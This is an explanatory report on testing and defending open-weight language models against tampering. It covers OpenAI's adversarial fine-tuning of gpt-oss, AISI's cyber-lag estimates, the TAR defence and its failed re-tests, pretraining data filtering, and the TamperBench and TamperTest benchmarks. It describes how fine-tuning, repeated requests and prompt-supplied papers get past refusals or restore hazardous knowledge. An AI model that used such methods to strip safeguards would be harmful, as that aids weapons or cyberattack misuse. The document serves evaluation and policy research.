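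OpenAI rejected a recommendation to stop counting the test with published protocols toward the threshold. The reason for the recommendation was that the test covered real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap. Keeping the test helped the case for release because the altered model had fallen short of the expert score on it, although the model also did so on the unpublished protocols.

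METR (2025) reviewed only the method and did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Outsiders can now repeat the experiment on the public model, though they cannot test most companies' safety claims this way.

### The comparison with models already public

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had developed this idea of marginal risk into a method. They looked at research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that it was not good enough to show how much open models added to existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

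1. specify the threat;
2. analyse the risk that exists without open models;
3. analyse the existing defences;
4. give evidence of the marginal risk of releasing the weights;
5. analyse how hard it would be to defend against this added risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) could describe a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to assess openness.

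OpenAI's study is mainly evidence for the fourth step. It also specifies an attacker, measures existing models and discusses its uncertainties at length. It barely covers defences, such as controls on dangerous materials, so it can't show how much a few extra points on a biology test would matter in practice.

On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what was already available. They had not fine-tuned the other models to do harm, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

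The scores don't measure how easy a model is to use, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger and need more than one. A smaller model that only matches their scores can still make the same capability available to more people.

The assessed risk also depended on timing, and the same weights would have looked riskier a few weeks earlier. When SecureBio began its assessment, DeepSeek R1 was the strongest open-weight model available for comparison, and the altered gpt-oss generally beat it. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that these models were competitive with the altered gpt-oss, and it relied on this result when it concluded that the release changed little.

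This reflects a general weakness of marginal comparisons. Suppose a regulator lets a company publish any model that scores no more than 4 points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous skills. If the best score is 30%, ten successive releases, each 4 points above the last, can raise it to 70% without breaking the rule. Developers who skip the tests can raise it faster, which also raises the limit for everyone else. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could reach High or beyond without any single large step, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

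An absolute limit stops the drift, but it is harder to justify once a model above the limit is public. Keeping a similar model private then does little to hinder attackers, and legitimate users lose a useful product. A company deciding whether to release one model can reasonably judge the consequences by comparing it with models already available. A regulator is responsible for the whole series of releases, so it has more reason to insist on a fixed limit, preferably before the first model crosses it.

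### Four to seven months behind on cyberattacks

The baseline has risen a good deal since gpt-oss. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open-weight models with earlier hosted ones. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

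AISI estimates that one of the simulated attacks, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. OpenAI used different simulations, so the results are not directly comparable, but in August 2025 no model had completed any of OpenAI's simulations unaided. A company that relied only on a marginal comparison could now publish a model with much stronger cybersecurity skills than any model OpenAI tested then.

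AISI considers its evidence from the long attacks weaker, because it comes from only a few simulations. The simulations also lack active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The estimate covers only cybersecurity, though The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on biology too.

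The lag is not a reliable guide to when open-weight models will reach a given capability. Two hosted models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI says its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. AISI and its US counterpart later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

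### How common these tests have become

Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in ordinary evaluations.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, make a broader case. They argue that developers mostly use evaluation methods designed for hosted models, which miss the particular risks of published weights, and they propose methods proportional to those risks. They then reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the criteria they counted, and most met none. (Casper is a co-author, so the two findings are not fully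 independent.)

The EU code of practice now requires signatories to test models as a capable attacker would, which should make such tests more common among them. The tests can also be useful when a company keeps its weights private. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of prompt-based attacks that the testers had held back. Tampering can therefore reveal weaknesses that users of a hosted model might find later.

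Government testing covers part of the gap for models from developers that have not signed. AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and it planned to test Kimi K3 after Moonshot had published the weights, too late to inform the decision to release them. Refusals hardly interfered with this testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got around the refusals by repeating the request, and Kimi K3 helped with offensive operations without refusing. For models like these, testing the released version shows roughly what an attacker would get by removing the refusals, but not what further training in dangerous skills would add.

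### Inkling and the proposal to widen access in stages

A second developer, Thinking Machines, has since reported a worst-case test. It released Inkling in July (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). The model has 975 billion parameters, according to Willison's *Inkling* (2026). In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company reports that it fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, and that these versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

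This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines gives its conclusions but no scores, and Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he expected from a US developer. The only training the company describes for these tests is training the models to comply, whereas OpenAI went on to train for biology and cybersecurity. But four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, one of them on weapons and cyberattacks. Thinking Machines also considered whether features such as image input and easy customisation would make harmful capabilities easier to use, which OpenAI's scores did not measure.

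OpenAI based its decision mainly on the marginal comparison, and it accepts that this won't be enough as its models approach the frontier. For those models, it proposes widening access in stages. The developer might first let a small group use the model through its servers, then let the public use it under monitoring. Vetted defenders could fine-tune a hosted copy to build protective tools, and vetted researchers could study the model's internal workings. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and it might never publish the weights.

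Unlike a single test before release, the stages would let the developer see how people actually try to misuse the model while it can still withdraw access, and would give defenders time to repair their systems. But real attackers may wait for the weights rather than reveal their methods to a company that is monitoring them. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in the proposal, because one stage would use the kind of hosted fine-tuning service it sells.

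The think tank CFG also wants stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggests that some weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop, but it promises a more detailed framework covering both.

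## TAR: training a model to resist tampering

OpenAI's test estimated what an attacker could get gpt-oss to do by fine-tuning it. A developer that finds the result unacceptable can keep the weights private or try to make the fine-tuning fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a training method for making it fail, called Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. If such a method worked reliably, a regulator could require a model's safeguards to withstand a stated amount of tampering, which is one of the few outcome-based requirements that still make sense once the weights are public.

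TAR is mainly meant to keep attackers from getting hazardous knowledge from a model, though Tamirisa and colleagues also tried using it to preserve refusals. They assume that the attacker has the weights and can fine-tune them freely, but won't use a significant fraction of the computing used in the original training. Anyone with that much computing available could train a model without safeguards.

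### Rehearsing the attack

TAR trains a model by repeatedly attacking it and adjusting its weights so that the same attack would be less effective next time.

1. The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard. It trains the model to turn hazardous text into random internal signals while processing other text as before. Fine-tuning can easily undo this on its own.
2. In the inner loop, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text, as an attacker would. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.
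3. At several points in this simulated attack, the developer measures how uncertain the copy is about other hazardous text, and calculates which change to the weights would make it more uncertain.
4. In the outer loop, the developer discards the copy and applies those changes to the original weights, along with a change that protects the model's ordinary abilities.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, 750 times in the main experiments.

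In simpler symbols than the paper's, the training looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

λ₁ · E[*T*(attack(*θ*))] + λ₂ · *K*(*θ*).

- attack(*θ*) is the set of weights that results from a simulated attack on *θ*, and E is the average over simulated attacks.
- *T* is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model is very uncertain about hazardous text.
- *K* is the retention loss, which is low when the model still handles harmless text as it did before.
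- λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the two goals.

*T* is the negative of the entropy of the attacked model's predictions. A language model predicts the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability *p*, and the entropy of that prediction is −Σ *p* log *p*. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one token and reaches its maximum, about 1.39, if the model gives each token 25%. Minimising *T* therefore pushes the attacked model towards giving every token the same probability.

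Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models" in 2023, using an older kind of language model. Their method also simulates attacks, but it tries to maximise the attacker's loss, meaning the model's error on the harmful task. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this objective, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell, so an attacker who kept going would have succeeded. With entropy as the target, the model eventually learned to resist throughout the simulated attack.

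The retention loss has two parts:

*K*(*θ*) = E[prediction error on harmless text + ‖*h*(*θ*) − *h*(*θ*₀)‖²].

Here *h* stands for the model's internal signals as it reads the text, and *θ*₀ for its weights just before the rehearsals begin. The second part penalises the model for processing harmless text differently from before.

Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of a 64-step attack would take far too much computing. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift *d* in the weights, works out which adjustment would help at *θ* + *d*, and applies it to the original weights *θ*. Even with this shortcut, Tamirisa and colleagues used eight 80-gigabyte chips to harden a model with 8 billion parameters, and they say larger models will need a more efficient version.

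### The results TAR's developers reported

The researchers used TAR to train Llama 3 8B to keep failing questions about biology, chemistry and computer security even after someone tampered with it. The questions were harmless multiple-choice stand-ins for dangerous ones, like those Dombrowski and colleagues used, and random guessing would get about 25% right.

In the 2024 preprint, the researchers attacked the hardened models in 28 ways. Most attacks lasted 1,000 steps and some lasted 5,000. The undefended model scored 70.5% in biology, while the hardened one scored 24.0% before the attacks and an average of 31.3% after them. Models protected by four other methods averaged between 57% and 60% after the same attacks. The researchers claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after "thousands of steps of fine-tuning".

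The conference version, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), claims resistance to only hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Its attacks lasted 500 steps by default. The researchers used 26 attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other fields, and ran each one three times.

| Field | Undefended model | Hardened model before attacks | After attacks, average | After the most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
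| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 68% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 38% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 36% |

On average TAR did much better than its rivals, the best of which let biology scores climb back to 61.3%. But one biology attack restored nearly all of the lost score, and five others took it above 50%. In chemistry and computer security the most successful attacks recovered a little over half of the gap between guessing and the undefended model's score. (These figures are themselves averages over three runs, so a single run may have done better.)

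The protection also reduced the models' accuracy on general-knowledge questions outside the restricted field by 10.6 percentage points on average, from about 68% to 57%. A developer that competes on benchmark scores would be reluctant to accept that drop.

In one test, harmless customisation still worked. Fine-tuning the biology model on economics raised its economics score by five points and its score on the hazardous biology questions by only two. A biologist might have more trouble, because when TAR withstands an attack, the model also loses general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that the same could happen to an honest user whose training data includes some of the restricted material.

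TAR did little to protect refusals from tampering. After five attacks, a model trained with TAR still gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 model.

### Why thousands of steps became hundreds

The claim narrowed because other researchers repeated the tests. Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, re-examined TAR and an earlier defence with colleagues at Princeton and Google. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that TAR's resistance to 1,000-step attacks depended on the random order of the attacker's training examples.

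Tamirisa and colleagues then traced the cause to a fault in a software library, which overrode their instruction to shuffle the examples differently in each attack. As a result, the evaluation used only orders that the model had already encountered during hardening. Once they fixed the fault, the model resisted consistently for about 500 steps, after which the outcome varied from run to run.

They had also found hazardous material in a supposedly harmless dataset they had used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. They cleaned the data and trained new models. Both mistakes were innocent and would have been hard to spot from the published scores.

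### The re-test of TAR and RepNoise

Rosati and colleagues published the earlier defence, RepNoise, in 2024. It trains a model so that its internal signals for harmful questions and answers move towards random noise. Its developers reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi and colleagues tested each defence only against the kind of attack it was supposed to withstand. They used the developers' released models and, at first, the developers' own code. For TAR, they ran three of the original biology attacks five times each, letting the order of the examples vary.

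In the original evaluation, two of these attacks failed completely and the third brought the score back to about 45%. In the re-test, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the undefended model's score. The original scores fell within the range of the new runs, so the first evaluation could be reproduced, but it had included too few runs to show how well the attacks could work. RepNoise failed in a similar way. Under two of the three settings that Qi and colleagues repeated, its worst run was almost as harmful as the unprotected Llama 2 model.

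Other modest changes, such as running the same attack with a widely used training program instead of the developers' own, made the attacks succeed more consistently. Even without fine-tuning, the first released version of the TAR biology model scored about 25% on the standard test but above 45% when the researchers reformatted the questions and read its full answers. The second version no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

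Qi and colleagues also doubted that either method had removed the knowledge. If a model has lost knowledge of a subject, training it on something else should not restore that knowledge. Yet 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions, and the TAR model largely recovered its biology score after training only on material that the method was not meant to remove. TAR seems to have worked partly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable. That can stop a careless attacker, but the knowledge is still in the weights, where a more careful attacker can recover it.

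The hardened model answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused, another side effect that the original evaluation missed.

### What a durability score depends on

The re-test ran its TAR attacks for 1,000 steps, so it doesn't directly contradict the narrower claim in the conference version. But it shows why a regulator should be cautious about a developer's own durability score.

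In terms of R(M, A, B), a regulator wants to know the worst result that any attack in A can achieve, but TAR's headline figures were averages over a list of attacks that its developers had compiled. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 original biology attacks were variants of one approach on one dataset. TAR's developers acknowledged in the preprint that two attacks of another type defeated it, but these made up only a fourteenth of the average. A developer could improve such a score without changing the model by adding more attacks that it already knows will fail.

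Suppose a rule required a hardened model to score no more than 40% on hazardous questions after tampering. Judged by the averages in the conference version, TAR would pass in all three fields. Judged by the most successful attack, it would pass in chemistry and computer security but score 68% in biology. (A limit of 40% would also be too generous in chemistry and computer security, where the undefended model scored less than 50%.)

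A model's resistance also depends on which attacks are simulated in training. Tamirisa and colleagues found that adding one more type of simulated attack cut the average biology score after tampering from 44.9% to 35.2%. For real attacks of that type, the score fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. They reasonably present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. But a developer who knows the test attacks in advance can also train against them, and the resulting score will overstate how well the model resists other attacks. An outside tester would need some attacks that the developer hasn't seen, and enough repeated runs to find the occasional ones where the safeguard fails.

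Qi and colleagues leave open that durability claims can be useful, and compare them to the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. One common rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. Someone might still be able to open it, but a buyer knows what the rating covers. A similar claim for a model would have to name the kinds of tampering, the budget and the number of attempts, and report the worst result.

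### Whether raising the cost is enough

The TAR paper recommends that developers use the method to supplement other measures, and doesn't claim that it makes a model safe to publish. It accepts that attackers can eventually get around TAR, but argues that they need more resources at the outset. It also suggests that TAR could help developers meet the duty of reasonable care in negligence law. Henderson and colleagues had likewise presented their self-destructing models as a way to increase the resources needed for misuse.

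Qi and colleagues agree that such defences may make tampering harder in some cases. They also see a use for weaker protection that only stops harmless fine-tuning from accidentally removing safeguards.

TAR's value against a deliberate attacker depends on how much it raises the cost of an attack. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suppose an attempt costs $30 and succeeds one time in five. The attacker will need five attempts on average, which cost $150 in total. The defence has made the attack five times as expensive, but the extra $120 would deter hardly anyone planning a biological attack. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, though, and failed attempts also take time and skill.

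Raising the average effort needed to tamper with a model helps most against people who act alone and lack expertise, provided that nobody has already shared an altered version. A regulator could reasonably give a developer some credit for this when judging whether the developer took care, but would still need to ask what the model can do once the defence has failed.

### The level that outsiders have confirmed

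Casper and colleagues reviewed this research in 2026. Their co-authors came from both sides of the dispute and included Dan Hendrycks, a senior author of the TAR paper, and Peter Henderson, a senior author of the re-test. They report that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. As far as they know, the best independently confirmed result is resistance to several hundred steps. Ordinary safety training and methods for making a model forget usually fail within dozens of steps.

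Part of that gap may come from differences in units. An attack that uses 10,000 examples in batches of 32 takes only about 313 steps, so a developer's claim of 10,000 examples and an outsider's finding of 300 steps could describe the same attack. Casper and colleagues complain that researchers variously measure attacks in tokens, steps, compute or effort. But TAR's claim was in steps from the start, and it still fell from thousands to hundreds.

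Newer defences are not clearly more resistant. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) again found such methods vulnerable. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal, because someone running a model on their own machine can manipulate its prompts or internal signals, which takes far fewer resources and leaves the weights unchanged. A requirement that counted only fine-tuning steps would not cover such attacks.

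Casper and colleagues suggest that defences might last longer if developers trained models against a wider variety of attacks, or began hardening them during pre-training. They also raise the possibility that no method applied to a finished model can deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. They see more promising results from models that never learned the hazardous material.

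## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

TAR tries to make hazardous material inaccessible in a model that has already learned it. Data filtering removes the material from the training text, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported in *Deep Ignorance* that models trained on filtered text withstood over ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models protected after training.

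### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Refusing is a general behavior that a model applies to many requests, so training on a handful of examples can undo it across subjects. Facts are more independent of one another. Training a model to explain how one virus spreads does not teach it how to grow another, so an attacker has to supply text on each missing topic.

O'Brien and colleagues quote research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has. A little more fine-tuning removes the wrapper and the ability comes back. If the model never learned the ability in pre-training, removing the wrapper won't expose it.

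However, a model can learn a subject from text that seems to be about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from short phrases quoted in its English training documents.

### The filter and the biology tests

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers removed biology relevant to weapons, using one or both of these stages:

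1. A program searches every document for terms on a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on potentially hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, trained to recognise hazardous biology, reads the remaining documents and rejects those it considers too risky.

Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and rejected every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the total. Much of the rejected text was probably harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the second-stage classifier, when it catches 98% of hazardous documents, is wrong about more than half of the documents it flags.

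A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology just by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model considered each answer without seeing the others.

| Filtering | Biology, alternatives shown | Biology, alternatives hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
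|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list only, then both stages for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the alternatives were hidden, filtering brought the models' scores down to roughly the 25% expected from guessing, but when they were shown, it removed at most half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The remaining advantage may come from skill at taking tests or from knowledge in documents the filters missed. General ability changed by less than two percentage points.

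These were weak models. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one scored above 50% on the full biology test, and did not turn them into assistants. A stronger model might be better at working out the missing facts from the science left in its training data.

### How much fine-tuning the models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the hazardous biology text, over 10,000 steps. They did four runs, using two kinds of fine-tuning, and report that the filtered models resisted learning the material throughout. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the defences applied after training, but it did not change the filtered models' biology scores, as one would expect if those models really lacked the knowledge.

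As with TAR, the main figure comes from the people who built the defence. But a filter isn't trained against any particular attack, so the result is less likely to depend on which attacks the developers prepared for.

Other groups found smaller advantages for filtering. Rathi and Radford compared it with a well-known method for making a finished model forget, using models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest model, undoing the filtering of whole documents took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing the forgetting. Shilov and colleagues found a larger gap in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where undoing the filtering took 85 to 92 million tokens, about seven times the 13 million needed to undo the forgetting. Both groups measured how well a model predicted text on the subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers. Filtering seems harder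 to undo than forgetting, but how much harder is uncertain.

The attack was also small, using about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training and taking 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, and they expect good data to be the main obstacle. The research datasets they drew on and the accompanying tests had cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. They don't know how good an attacker's data would have to be.

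### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could easily answer using the summary of a particular biology paper. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the information.

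Deep Ignorance points out that a person who can find the right passage to give the model could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is fair when one summary answers the question, but less reassuring if a novice gives the model fifty papers and asks it to combine them into a plan.

This weakness may partly explain the disappointing results for gpt-oss. OpenAI wrote in its model card, quoted by Fortune (2025), that it filtered the pre-training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". But Casper and colleagues cite the OpenAI study as finding the filtering ineffective. The altered model could search the web, which can supply what a filter removed. The filter may also have missed a lot. O'Brien and colleagues found that no large developer that mentioned filtering gave precise details of what it had removed or how it had checked it. Stella Biderman, a co-author,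 told Fortune that the companies were "incredibly secretive" about pre-training.

Anthropic did publish the results of its own experiment, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the other tests. Guessing scores 25%, so the filtered model kept two-thirds of its advantage over chance. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost accuracy.

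### Subjects and behaviours that are hard to separate

A developer can filter much of virology out of a model's training data without making the model noticeably worse at most office work. Computer security is harder to isolate because attackers and defenders share so many skills. Filtering out security knowledge would also make the model worse at writing secure software. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful skills so closely tied to useful ones. They add that filtering has worked better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics.

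Filtering is also a poor way to change how a model behaves. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) shapes behaviour partly by rewriting sensitive text. One format keeps the original ideas in the training data but presents them as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why some of them are sensitive. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. A model doesn't need that kind of knowledge to be rude or willing to help with a crime.

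### Finer filters and removable modules

Research in 2026 has tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore while discarding less of the useful text. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many training tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

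The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models. But larger filtered models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to match unfiltered ones.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by training a model away from medical text during pre-training. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the model's ability to predict medical text took more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as it did after filtering alone.

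Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but confines the knowledge to parts that the developer can delete. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the rest of the model does so only some of the time. Deleting the module leaves a model much like one trained without those papers. A developer could publish the reduced model and host the full one for vetted users, as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) also proposes. Vaccine researchers could then still use a model trained on virology, which ordinary filtering would rule out for everyone.

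*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects that withholding parameters undermines the purpose of open-weight release. The objection is strongest for researchers who want to study the withheld subject. Other users could still download, run and alter nearly the whole model.

According to a press release from AE Studio, which led the work on modules, co-author Judd Rosenblatt has argued that the strongest open models should be American ones with dangerous capabilities removed before release. The experiments are still far from supporting that policy. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers had not yet worked out how to turn such models into assistants. Their simulated attacker fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect stronger attackers to recover part of the missing ability. The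 cybersecurity tests measured how well the models predicted research papers, so they don't show whether a model that still writes good code could break into a computer.

### Filtering as a required step, or ignorance as a required result

To require filtering, a regulator would have to name the subjects to remove and impose the rule before training begins. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may not discover that its filter is bad until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again. Inspectors would need to see the filter and samples of what it accepted and rejected, because they can't reconstruct the training data from the weights.

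Even a careful inspection of the filter could be misleading. In Anthropic's study, one classifier did best on artificial test documents, but when the researchers added it as a second stage of filtering, the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data.

An outcome-based requirement would instead set a maximum score on tests of dangerous knowledge, measured after testers remove any refusals. The testers would need questions that the developer had not seen and that a model could not answer through test-taking tricks. They could then fine-tune the model on harmless text to check that the knowledge was absent and not just hidden. They could also fine-tune it on a fixed amount of relevant text to measure how quickly it learns the subject.

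The limit should apply to a model's score itself, not to its improvement over an unfiltered version. Removal had a greater relative effect on Roland and colleagues' larger models, but they acknowledge that these models still had more knowledge of the removed subjects than the smaller ones did. The regulator would also have to decide whether a model fails if it can use dangerous papers supplied in a prompt. If so, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models would probably fail.

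Neither rule would stop a capable attacker who has their own data. Filtering lowers R(M, prompts and modifications, B) while the attacker's budget B is small, but has much less effect once B includes a good dataset on the missing subject. For example, Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improves some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities.

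An expert who can assemble and check the hazardous data needed to retrain the model may need its help least, but could post the retrained model for people who know nothing about the subject. Far fewer people could do this than can remove refusals, because it takes both the data and the knowledge to select it.

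## TamperBench and proposals to set a tamper-resistance standard

The developers of TAR and of the filtered models each chose their own attacks and their own measure of success, so their published scores don't show which defence is stronger. A regulator that wanted to require tamper resistance would first need a common test. Two research groups proposed one in 2026.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

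*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened. Each model was subjected to nine kinds of tampering. Six used fine-tuning meant to remove refusals, two used harmless fine-tuning that might weaken refusals by accident, and one manipulated the model's internal signals while it ran.

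The re-test of TAR showed that small changes to an attack can decide whether it works. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried 40 variations of every attack on every model, about 7,500 attempts, and kept the most harmful result for each pair of attack and model. An automatic judge rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a badly damaged model would be little help to an attacker. Without that condition, the most harmful version of one Qwen model fell from 59% to 18% on the general test.

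None of the 21 models resisted tampering. Their worst scores were all above 0.74, and those of the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of fine-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the models, but simpler forms were nearly as damaging, so defending against that form alone would help little. In a smaller trial, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 under an attack that brought the 8B version to 0.83.

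The rankings among models are less clear. Qwen3 models resisted tampering slightly better after the training that turns them into assistants, while Llama 3 models resisted it slightly worse. The TAR defense lowered the worst result for Llama 3 8B by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of its answers were just in the wrong format, and more lenient marking raised its score to 24%.

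The researchers themselves also applied seven published defences to three models, and no defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. An earlier abstract of *TamperBench* named the Triplet method as a leading defence, but the conference version doesn't repeat this claim. Regulators should be cautious about writing such rankings into rules.

TamperBench's results cover only refusals. Hossain and colleagues say their software can also test models that lack dangerous knowledge, but they haven't yet tested any.

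### Measuring resistance throughout an attack

A test at the end of an attack doesn't show how long the model held out. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combine the results into a "tamper resistance integral":

TRI = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *S*(*t*) · *C*(*t*) d*t*

- *T* is the length of the attack in steps.
- *S*(*t*) is safety at step *t*, the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong.
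- *C*(*t*) is capability, the model's average score on three general tests.

(The paper's formula leaves out the division by *T*, but its published values are all below 1, which implies it.)

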